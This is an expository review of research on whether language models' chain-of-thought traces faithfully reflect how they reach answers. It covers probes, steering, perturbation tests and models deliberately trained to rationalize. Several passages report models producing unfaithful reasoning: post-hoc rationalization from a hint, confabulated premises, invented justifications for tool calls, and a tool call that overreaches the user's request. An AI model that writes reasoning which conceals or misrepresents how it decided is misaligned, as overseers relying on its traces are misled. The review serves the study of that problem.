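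One experiment replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's trace with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original, to see whether the trace's content mattered. The model's accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the extra length accounted for some of the gain. On the first set, the benefit grew until the repeated text reached about 2,000 tokens, then shrank.

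This differs from Lanham and colleagues' 2023 result with dots. The most likely reason is training, since Gemini 2.5 Flash learned to reason at length before answering and their model did not, but the two experiments also used different tasks and filler. Either way, some newer models can do useful computation while producing text that reveals nothing about it.

Meaningless text never helped as much as real reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts mentioned in each trace, removed any that restated the question or gave away the answer, and gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning switched off. These facts recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. They call this effect "factual priming", after the way one idea brings related ideas to mind in people.

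A trace can pass a deletion test even if the facts in it are not the grounds for the answer. Suppose a user asks what year a bridge opened. The trace names the river, the engineer and another bridge by the same engineer, and then gives a year. Those facts don't imply the year, but they can make it easier for the model to recall. Deleting them might therefore change the answer, and if so, the trace would pass the test. Because the facts come from training, a prior can also act through the trace this way. When a trace contained a false fact, the final answer was substantially more likely to be false too.

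Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible conclusion in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, which covers softer tasks such as common-sense and analytical questions. Ordinary models, reasoning models and models trained to imitate a reasoning model's traces relied on their traces to different degrees. A trace's influence on the answer and its faithfulness didn't always go together.

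### Holding the answer fixed

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, have a model state its answer before its reasoning, reversing the usual order. Their method, MATCHA, searches for small changes to the question that ruin the reasoning but leave the answer correct.

In one test, researchers insert random tokens into the question, equal to about 20% of its length. They then calculate which replacements for these tokens would disturb the reasoning most and the answer least. One language model checks that the question still means the same, and another judges whether the new reasoning is wrong. In one example, Joan has 9 blue balloons, Sally 5 and Jessica 2. With the added tokens in the question, DeepSeek-R1-7B still gave the correct total of 16, but in its reasoning it counted two more balloons for a person called "Amps-bal", reached 18, and wrote that this did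 not match.

On questions they had originally answered correctly, the models kept the right answer but reasoned wrongly in 3.7% of cases for Qwen 2.5 7B and 13.7% for Llama 3 8B, averaged over three datasets. The other three models fell in between. Much of the effect comes from noise alone. On grade-school math, Llama 3 8B's rate was 14.7% with MATCHA and 10.0% when the researchers inserted random tokens instead. On these problems, MATCHA also made 46.3% of the model's previously correct answers wrong, about three times as many as stayed correct with bad reasoning.

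Jiang and colleagues interpret the failures as support for their "decoupling hypothesis", that models' answers and reasoning are only loosely connected. But when the answer comes first, the written reasoning can't have produced it, so the experiment is little evidence about models that reason before they answer. It is better evidence about coherence. A model skilled at defending whatever answer it gave would have written reasoning that reached 16. DeepSeek-R1-7B instead followed the garbled question to a different total, openly contradicting itself.

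### Models trained to rationalize

Researchers seldom know whether a trace is post hoc, so it is hard to check whether a test for post-hoc reasoning works. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) therefore built models with known faults. They fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on 5,000 examples of each of three puzzles, such as counting the business days between two dates. To produce post-hoc reasoning, they put the correct answer in the prompt and trained the model to write a trace leading up to it.

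They chose puzzles that are hard to solve without a trace. Another small model, Qwen3-4B, solved 15% to 18% of them without reasoning and 92.5% to 100% with it. A healthy model should therefore depend on its trace, which reduces the problem that Bentham and colleagues identified.

One of their measures, called necessity, compares the probability of the model's answer with its trace, p, with the probability when they tell it not to reason, q:

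Necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

Necessity is about 0.91 if p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, and 0 if p and q are equal. Two other measures replace the trace. One uses a paraphrase to detect coded reasoning, and the other uses a trace for an unrelated puzzle to detect reasoning that the original trace doesn't show.

Necessity fell during training in the post-hoc models, relative to a healthy baseline, on all three puzzles. The measure can therefore identify a model built to rationalize, but this was an easy case because the prompt still contained the correct answer during the test. The model could copy that answer even when the researchers removed the trace. A prior-driven answer would have to come from the model itself, and the experiment doesn't show whether necessity would detect rationalization in that case.

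The formula also exaggerates small differences when the model is confident. If removing the trace lowers the probability of the answer from 0.99 to 0.90, necessity is 0.83, almost as high as for a drop from 0.9 to 0.1. The trace would look essential even though the model would nearly always give the same answer without it. Liu and colleagues raise another problem, which affects most tests of this kind. When the trace is missing or irrelevant, a model may do worse because the input is unfamiliar, not because it needed the reasoning.

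*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compares automatic measures with human judgments of faithfulness from FaithCoT-Bench. It reports AUROC, the probability that a measure rates a randomly chosen unfaithful trace as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Method | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
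|---|---|---|---|
| Measures based on the model's behavior | 0.696 at most | 0.63 to 0.67 | Not detectably above chance |
| Language model as judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

Marking every wrong answer as suspicious also scored 0.696, matching or beating every specially designed measure. This works because 69% of the traces people had labeled unfaithful led to wrong answers. For prior-driven mistakes, the discouraging results are in the wrong-answer column. The judge's advantage deserves some caution because a judge and a human annotator both rely on the text, and Jacovi and Goldberg warned that reading an explanation can't establish whether it is faithful.

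### Consistency between outputs

Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests measure self-consistency, not faithfulness, also applies to tests that damage the trace. Bentham and colleagues note that when Parcalabescu and Frank ran several tests side by side, the results varied widely between models and datasets. That would be surprising if all the tests measured the same faithfulness.

Their alternative, CC-SHAP, leaves the trace intact. It estimates how much each word of the input contributes to the answer and how much it contributes to the explanation, and compares the two. The estimates are Shapley values, which come from game theory. The value of a word is the average change in the probability of the output when the word is visible instead of hidden, taken over many combinations of the other words. After rescaling the values to proportions, CC-SHAP takes the cosine similarity of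 the two lists:

CC-SHAP = Σ aⱼeⱼ / (√Σ aⱼ² × √Σ eⱼ²)

Here aⱼ is word j's contribution to the answer and eⱼ is its contribution to the explanation. The score is 1 when the words contribute to both in the same proportions, and it can fall as low as −1 because a word can also make an output less likely.

Suppose the words "great", "another" and "Monday" contribute 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to the rationale for "joy". If they contribute 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to the label, the score, which is the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions, is 0.99. If the label instead comes from a general tendency to predict "joy" and the contributions are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the score is 0.59.

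This measure resembles the feature importance test by Wiegreffe and colleagues but doesn't require retraining the model. It also gives a degree of agreement instead of a pass or fail, and doesn't give the model a damaged trace. Parcalabescu and Frank still classify it as a measure of self-consistency, so even a score of 0.99 would not show that the rationale is faithful.

### Which routes the tests can exclude

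A prior belief can shape the trace that produces the answer, determine the answer before the model writes the trace, or influence the trace and the answer separately. The tests only partly distinguish these three possibilities.

| Test | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting or removing the trace | The answer changes | An answer wholly settled in advance or wholly separate from the trace |
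| Cutting or removing the trace | The answer stays | None of the routes, since the model may use a trace it doesn't need |
| Adding a mistake | The answer follows the mistake | An answer wholly settled in advance or wholly separate from the trace |
| Adding a mistake | The answer stays | An answer produced by the trace, provided the model did not notice and correct the mistake |
| Paraphrasing | Accuracy stays the same | None of the routes, only a hidden code in the wording |
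| Filler text | Accuracy rises | None of the routes, though it shows that length alone can help |
| MATCHA | The reasoning fails and the answer stays | An answer produced by the trace, which the order of writing had already excluded |
| CC-SHAP | High or low agreement | None of the routes |

The word "wholly" matters in this table because a model may lean toward "joy" from the start and still change its answer after a sentence about sarcasm. A changed answer also shows only that the model can respond to its trace. An altered trace that supports "annoyance" might change a label that the original trace had accompanied but not caused.

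Researchers still have to change the model's internal state to tell whether an answer was settled before the trace or the prior produced it alongside the trace. Cox and colleagues do this in addition to removing and substituting traces.

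## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can look for an answer in a model's internal state before the model writes any of its trace. If the state after reading "Great, another Monday" already indicates "joy", they can shift it toward "annoyance" and see whether the trace changes along with the label. These experiments require access to the model's activations, so nearly all of them use open-weight models, many of them small.

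### Reading and steering activations

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, often several thousand, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads information from these activations. Researchers train it to predict the model's eventual answer, using activations from many questions and the answers the model gave.

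A difference-of-means probe needs only two averages. For yes-or-no questions it is

w = average activation before "yes" answers − average activation before "no" answers

The result, w, is a direction in the space of activations. Researchers predict the answer to a new question from the cosine similarity between the question's activations and w. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 2) for "no". Then w is (2, −1). A new question with activations (2.5, 1) has a similarity of 0.66 and probably leads to "yes", while one with (1, 3) has a similarity of −0.14 and probably leads to "no". The usual score for a probe is its AUC, also called AUROC, which here measures how often a "yes" question has a higher similarity to w than a "no" question.

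A probe shows that information is present, but the model may make no use of it. To test that, researchers steer the model by adding the direction to its activations x while it writes:

x′ = x + αw

α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes toward "no". With α at 1, the activations (1, 3) become (3, 2), and their similarity to w rises from −0.14 to 0.50. If the model now answers "yes" instead of "no", the direction has some causal influence on the answer.

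### Answers that a probe can read before the trace

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox and colleagues used both techniques on five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Each prompt had four demonstrations with reasoning and ended in "Let's think step by step:". The probe read the activations at that final colon, before the model generated any text. The researchers shuffled which option was (A) and which was (B), so the probe had to predict the content of the answer rather than its letter.

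They also repeated two tests on the text. In one, they replaced the trace with an ellipsis. In the other, GPT-5 made small edits to the trace, such as adding a negation, so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The ranges in the table cover the five models, and the gains are averages over them.

| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy gain from the trace | Answers changed, trace removed | Answers changed, wrong trace |
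|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1.2 points | 2% to 14% | 52% to 78% |
| Social norms | 0.99 to 1.00 | −0.2 points | 0% to 2% | 10% to 38% |
| Sports | 0.81 to 0.96 | 9.4 points | 10% to 52% | 16% to 54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | 9.7 points | 0% to 20% | 18% to 40% |

On anachronisms and social norms, the probes predicted the models' answers almost perfectly, including many of their mistakes. Qwen 2.5 3B got only 78.8% of the anachronism questions right, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.996. A probe that tracked only the correct answer could not have scored that high.

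Logical deduction had the lowest AUC and the largest average gain from the trace. Cox and colleagues infer that on this task the models work out the answer while they write. This fits the differences between tasks, but not those between models. Gemma 2 9B gained most from the trace on logical deduction, going from 65.4% to 89.6%, and also had the highest AUC. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest AUC. Its answers were right only 62% of the time, so a probe may have had little to find except guesses.

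Removing the trace changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Each percentage is based on 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, so one changed answer is two percentage points. Replacing the trace with a wrong one changed more answers than replacing it with an ellipsis in 19 of the 20. Cox and colleagues describe the answer as formed before the trace but "held defeasibly", meaning that later text can overrule it, which is a weaker commitment than "pre-committed answer" suggests.

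The removal test also doesn't show when the model reached its answer. On logical deduction, Qwen 2.5 3B never changed its answer when the trace was removed, although the probe's AUC was only 0.69. Either the answer was already present at the colon in a form the simple probe could not detect, or the model worked it out a few tokens later, while processing "So the best answer is".

### Traces that follow a forced wrong answer

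Cox and colleagues then took questions the models had answered correctly and steered them toward the wrong answer. They added the direction w at every token after the prompt, in the layer where the probe worked best. As a comparison, they pushed the activations equally far in random directions at right angles to w. Steering along w changed more answers than the random pushes did for every model and task. The random pushes often changed up to about half of the answers, as expected if a model is reduced to guessing between two options. They had less effect on the larger models, so the effect of steering along w was easier to distinguish in those models.

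Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged the traces that accompanied the new, wrong answers. It labeled each trace on whether it contained a false premise and whether the answer would follow if everything in the trace were true, which gives four categories. The counts come from the first of two times GPT-5-mini labeled a random sample of 200 traces.

| Category | Premises | Does the answer follow? | Traces |
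|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | At least one false | Yes | 47 |
| Non-entailment | All true | No | 40 |
| Hallucination | At least one false | No | 108 |
| Sound reasoning | All true | Yes | 5 |

One example of confabulation concerns a sentence about Lionel Messi. Without steering, the model states a true premise and answers correctly. With α at 8, it writes "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and gives the wrong answer that this premise supports. In a case of non-entailment, the model correctly restates that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand, then calls that same statement implausible. In a case of hallucination, it misstates the information it has about the order of three birds on a branch, then rejects a statement that its description neither supports nor contradicts.

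Confabulation is the only one of the three failures that leaves the trace coherent, because its answer follows from its steps. Confabulated traces made up 23.5% of the sample, and adding the five traces that the judge called sound brings the share whose answer followed to 26%. That is lower than the 48% that experts found after Chochlakis and colleagues scrambled the demonstrations on morality. So a model often fails to write a coherent case for an answer it would not otherwise have given.

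These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary prior-driven answers. The sample mixes weak and strong steering, and hallucination became more common as steering grew stronger. At high strengths, more of the output was too garbled for the researchers to extract an answer. A prior learned in training does not garble the output this way, and the model has probably also learned reasons that go with it.

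The categories are somewhat unstable. When the judge labeled the traces a second time, 81.5% kept the same label, and most of the rest changed to "hallucination". The judge also had the correct answer, which may have prompted it to look for a false premise. On social norms, whether a premise is false can be a matter of opinion. One steered model defended "telling on people" as whistleblowing that protects others. The judge called this a false premise and the trace a confabulation, but someone who approves of reporting misconduct might call the same trace sound.

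### What the steering results can distinguish

Confabulation would be expected if the model wrote its trace to fit an answer it already had. Non-entailment is consistent with a prior that affects the trace and the answer separately, since the answer changes while the reasoning stays the same. Cox and colleagues cite the non-entailment cases as evidence that steering did not work only by changing the trace.

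The steering continued through the final answer, so it could have turned "yes" into "no" by acting directly on the last few tokens after a good trace. Such a case would count as non-entailment even if the answer normally depended on the trace. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the phrase that announces the answer. If non-entailment then disappeared, those cases would have been side effects of the method.

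Another possible explanation for confabulation is that steering changes what the model recalls about Messi, and the model then reasons to its answer in the ordinary way. When the researchers looked up the vocabulary words closest to each direction, many were gibberish, but some fit the task, such as "impossible" for anachronisms and "unacceptable" and "inappropriate" for social norms. They conclude that the probes detect general concepts such as implausibility rather than a stored message like "my answer is A". Steering toward plausibility could therefore lead the model to associate Messi with basketball before it has an answer to justify. Cox and colleagues rightly argue that choosing a falsehood that supports the conclusion takes intact reasoning, but intact reasoning from a corrupted fact would produce the same text.

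They also steered only from right answers to wrong ones. For the Monday comment, steering from the wrong answer to the right one would be more useful. If steering toward "annoyance" made the model mention the sarcasm, that would suggest that the early lean toward "joy" had kept a correct reading out of the trace.

### Steering models that reason at length

Cox and colleagues had little success with the same method on GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The probe's AUC was considerably lower than for the other models on every task except anachronisms, where it was above 0.9. Steering changed hardly any more answers than random pushes did, even on anachronisms, where the researchers could predict the answer with the probe. They suspect that reinforcement learning makes the final answer of reasoning models depend more on the trace.

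Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with a different kind of decision, whether to call a tool. A tool is an outside program, such as a weather service, that a model can use by writing a request. They tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two collections of user requests. Before the first token of the trace, a probe predicted whether the model would call a tool with an AUC above 0.95 in three of the four pairings of model and collection, and above 0.90 in the fourth. The probe's accuracy dipped early in the trace and recovered toward the end. The prediction made before the first token agreed with the one at the end of the trace more than 80% of the time.

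They then steered the models toward or away from calling a tool, using 100 requests for each direction. The table shows how many decisions changed at the highest steering strength they tried.

| Model | Collection | Steered toward a call | Steered away from a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| Qwen3-4B, not thinking | When2Call | 29% | 18% |
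| Qwen3-4B, not thinking | BFCL | 27% | 20% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, thinking | When2Call | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, thinking | BFCL | 79% | 58% |

Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the changes described above were not just the result of disturbing the model. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned. This may simply be because steering is applied at every token, so a long trace gives it more chances to affect the decision.

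In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool available sets the volume. Without steering, the model replies that it can't play music. With steering, it notes the same problem but concludes that the user must want the volume function, and sets the volume to 100.

Two language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the steered traces by how they differed from the originals. When steering had added a tool call and the two judges agreed on a category, 108 of 161 traces relied on invented facts, default values or user intentions. Another 48 acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it for a weak reason, as in the "Baby Shark" case. When steering had removed a call, only 4 of 88 traces relied on invention. Most of the others hedged at length or went back and forth between the options. One spent several sentences on whether "Pleasanton" needed a state name. A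 model has to make up support for a call that makes no sense, but it can justify not making a call by raising real doubts.

Esakkiraja and colleagues told the judges which response was steered and in which direction, which may have primed them to see rationalization. Their category for invented facts also applies whether or not the decision follows from those facts, so it isn't equivalent to confabulation as Cox and colleagues use the term. For example, setting the volume to 100 would not play a song even if the user had wanted that function.

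The early probe may have detected features of the request more than a decision. The prompt often makes clear whether a suitable tool exists, and a model that detects this will usually act on it. The steering results are better evidence that the early signal matters, though the researchers kept steering while the model wrote.

### Following an answer through a long trace

An answer can also become settled partway through the trace. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for that point in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS 120B. The questions had four options each and came from GPQA-Diamond and from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions. At each stage of a trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

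- An attention probe read the activations of all the tokens so far and learned which ones to give weight to.
- The model itself had to answer immediately, as in Lanham and colleagues' early answering.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and named the answer it pointed to, or replied "N/A" if it pointed to none.

The attention probe was necessary because the answer was not readable at every token. On R1's traces for MMLU, a probe applied to one token at a time averaged 32% accuracy, barely above chance, while the attention probe averaged 88%. An attention probe trained on random labels reached only 28%, so the 88% did not come from the probe solving the questions by itself.

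On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the beginning of the trace, long before the text gave the answer away. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues divided each trace into twentieths and measured how differently the probe and the reader improved:

Gap = average of |change in probe accuracy − change in reader accuracy|

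The gap is large when the probe is right from the start and the reader catches up slowly, and close to 0 when both improve at the same rate.

| Model and questions | Probe and reader | Forced answer and reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

One paper calls reasoning on MMLU "performative" because the model keeps deliberating in writing when its activations already give the answer. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Throughout, a probe reading R1's activations predicted the final answer with more than 90% confidence.

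The gap depends partly on the reader, which was told to be cautious and reply "N/A" when in doubt. A less cautious reader would have caught up with the probe sooner. A gap near 0 also doesn't mean that the text contains as much information as the activations, because the measure compares how fast the probe and the reader improve. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe still stayed somewhat ahead of the reader.

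Some of R1's deliberation was genuine. Boppana and colleagues found that the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces. These traces contained 20 moments of backtracking, reconsideration or sudden realization per 1,000 steps, compared with 45 in the others. In a question about Python, R1 at first favored an answer that was right for an older version of the language. It then identified the difference between versions, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time as the text.

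They report in their abstract that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in belief, which is too strong for a rate that only doubles. They also found no consistent link within traces. R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's prediction on MMLU, but not on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed with the window size. So a model that writes "wait" is more likely to be working on a question it is unsure about, but its internal prediction may not be changing at that moment.

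In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) kept only the questions that a model could not answer correctly without a reasoning trace. They cut each trace after every sentence and measured the model's confidence in its answer. Confidence usually rose in one jump. For GPT-OSS 20B on competition math, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Gemma 4 26B often reached its final answer within the first 13% to 23% of the trace's tokens, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%.

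To see whether the rest of the trace mattered, the researchers altered numbers before or after the jump. GPT-OSS 20B kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later steps have little or no influence. But when half of the later numbers were altered, the model changed its answer in 28% of runs, even though the first part of the trace was unaltered. The later text seems unnecessary for reaching the answer but still able to change it.

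A single trace can therefore contain both reasoning that produces an answer and reasoning written after the model has reached it. Most of the trace may be the second kind on easy recall questions, but the questions that Scalena and colleagues kept required the model to reason before it reached an answer.

### Working backwards from a hint

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how parts of a computation affect one another inside a Claude model. In one case, as Cox and colleagues summarize it, the model took its answer directly from the prompt rather than from its intermediate reasoning. The circuit ran backwards from an answer the user had suggested to steps that would lead to it. For example, in a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4", five times the cosine had to equal 4, so the cosine had to be 0.8.

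This is the most direct evidence of post-hoc rationalization because it concerns how a particular step came about, not only when the answer became readable. Its scope is narrow, though. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) points out that such analyses cover a single pass, so they explain how the model computes only one token, and that outsiders can't repeat them because the model is closed. The suggested answer also came from the prompt rather than from the model's prior beliefs.

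Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied hints on a larger scale, with three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag in the prompt. They trained probes to predict whether the model would abandon its original answer for the hinted one, using only cases where the reasoning trace did not mention the hint. A probe on the model's activations before the trace predicted this about as well as GPT-5 nano did from the whole trace. A probe on the activations after the trace was better than GPT-5 nano at telling whether the model had followed the hint or would have given the same answer anyway.

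The early probe may be detecting uncertainty rather than a commitment, since a model that is unsure of an answer is probably more likely to follow a hint. GPT-5 nano is also a small model, and a stronger model might have found more in the text.

### When a readable answer is not a settled one

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint had favored. For two of the three models, the probes were right more than 86% of the time at the end of the trace. They worked well even when the model had rejected the hint. So an option can be easy to detect in a model's activations even when the model is about to choose a different one.

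Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, raise the related objection that a probe may detect the next word rather than a decision. A model that weighs several options writes their names, and just before it writes a name, its activations must contain what it needs to produce that name. They tested this on artificial puzzles with several candidate answers, at points where Qwen3.5-4B was about to mention a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. A probe identified the candidate it was about to mention 96.6% of the time. A probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

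The order reversed on exam questions. With Qwen3-8B and an attention probe like the one Boppana and colleagues used, the final answer was much easier to read than the next option. The probe beat a constant guess by 40 percentage points even before the model had mentioned any option. Han and colleagues can't say whether the model, the questions or the type of probe caused the reversal. Their result supports the claim that answers are readable early on exam questions, but it also shows that we can't assume this for other questions.

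This objection is weaker against probes that read the activations before the trace. The words that follow the colon after "Let's think step by step" open an explanation, such as a remark about what sport someone plays, and rarely name the answer.

A probe may correctly decode the final answer before the model itself can give it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares what probes could decode during calculations with the answers the model gave when asked directly at the same points. The direct answers usually became reliably correct only near the end of the trace. Boppana and colleagues avoid part of this problem because both their probes and their forced answers indicate that R1 has the answer early on MMLU.

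Steering tests whether an answer that can be read from inside the model also influences its output, but failed attempts are hard to interpret. Han and colleagues tried to push Qwen3.5-4B toward another candidate just before it answered, and none of the 400 answers changed. They had planned this as a check that the method worked, so they draw no causal conclusion from it. The same caution applies to the failed steering of GPT-OSS 20B on anachronisms. Its early answer may have had no influence on the final one, or the researchers may have pushed in the wrong direction or at the wrong layer.

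A model can also reach an answer early without relying on its prior. If it reads about an iPhone at the Battle of Iwo Jima, it can recognize the anachronism from the sentence itself before writing anything. None of these studies estimated a task prior, so they can't separate such cases from answers that the model would have given almost regardless of the question. Researchers could separate them by combining the probe with scrambled demonstrations. If the probe detected "joy" at the colon just as clearly whether or not the demonstrations were scrambled, the early answer would depend little on them. Changing the word "great" in the comment would then show how much the answer depended on that word.
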